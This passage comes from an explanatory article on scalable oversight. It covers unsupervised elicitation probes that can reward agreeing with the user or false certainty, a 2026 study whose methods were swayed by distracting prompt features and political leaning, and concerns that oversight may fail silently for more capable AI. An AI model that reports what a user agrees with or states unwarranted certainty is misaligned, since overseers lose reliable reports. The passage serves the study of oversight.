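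[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. The loss is therefore zero for a probe that gives 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one, but also for a probe that gives 1 to whichever version the user agrees with and 0 to the other, because neither term depends on which version is true.

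The formula also rewards false certainty. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that the knee will last ten years and 0.3 that it won't. Giving those probabilities produces a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, while giving 1 and 0 produces a loss of zero.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of both kinds on Llama 3.1 models. They created three difficulties that a developer might face without reliable labels.

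The first difficulty was a distracting feature in the prompt. Each school mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy much less. The researchers also wanted statements by politicians and other public claims sorted by factual correctness, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning.

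Canavan and colleagues then tested how well the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, which guessing would do half the time. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which had learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger, did so more than 75% of the time. It reached 87% with the larger Llama model but only 67% with the smaller one.

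In the last test, the one closest to uncheckable answers, the researchers mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores near the middle. Every method tested was as confident, or nearly as confident, about the political claims as about the mathematics. In their March 2026 post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers add that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

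No method did well on all three tests. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with unsupervised training, helped only sometimes. But the easy-to-hard training used only number comparisons, and the researchers didn't test fine-tuning the whole model. Larger models trained on more varied examples might generalize better. Political values are also an imperfect stand-in for the knee question, which will eventually have a correct answer.

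Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can be silent, because a developer who uses these methods for lack of correct labels has nothing to compare the results with. The AI Security Institute's paper similarly argues that a developer can't confirm that a skill has generalized to a task without some way of judging that task. For forecasts, a partial solution is to train on questions that resolve within a month and test on questions that take a year. A good result would support trusting the model over somewhat longer periods, but a ten-year forecast would still be an extrapolation.

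### What science can and cannot correct

Some researchers are optimistic about scalable oversight because people have arrived at truths that no one could verify at first. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. No one at the time knew the right answer, yet physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. These researchers argue that AI training might be able to copy how people arrive at such truths.

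Several parts of science have counterparts in AI training. Experiments resemble rewards based on outcomes, and peer review resembles a reward model or a debate judge. Investors pay for a promising idea before anyone knows whether it works, and a developer could similarly reward a model for findings that change a good forecast. If the coating experiment raises the forecast chance from 40% to 70% that the battery will last, the developer could reward the model now instead of in ten years, but would reward the wrong findings if the forecast were mistaken.

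But the aether also shows that experts can agree for a long time and still be wrong. New evidence and a better theory changed physicists' minds, and a rater in 1880 had neither. Science corrects itself less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Self-correction also depends on many people who care about a problem, work on it for years and report their failures honestly. Peer review can reward work that only looks good, and so can training a model on approval.

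The comparison also holds only if there is time to fix mistakes. The CAST trial corrected doctors' belief in flecainide, but too late for the patients who had already died. The AI Security Institute's paper raises this concern about AI systems far more capable than people. If a mistaken assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe that leaves researchers no chance to learn from it and try again.

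No experiment has yet settled whether methods tested on current AI models will keep working on systems that surpass people. An optimist could argue that each generation of AI will be only slightly more capable than the last, so researchers can find their mistakes while the systems are still weak. The paper acknowledges that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, but expresses doubt that the same methods will work on systems more capable than people.

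Some developers can learn from a small trial first. For example, a battery company can put the coating in 1,000 cars and watch them for several years before putting it in a million. This works because a few early failures would be tolerable and would show up in time for the company to change its plan.
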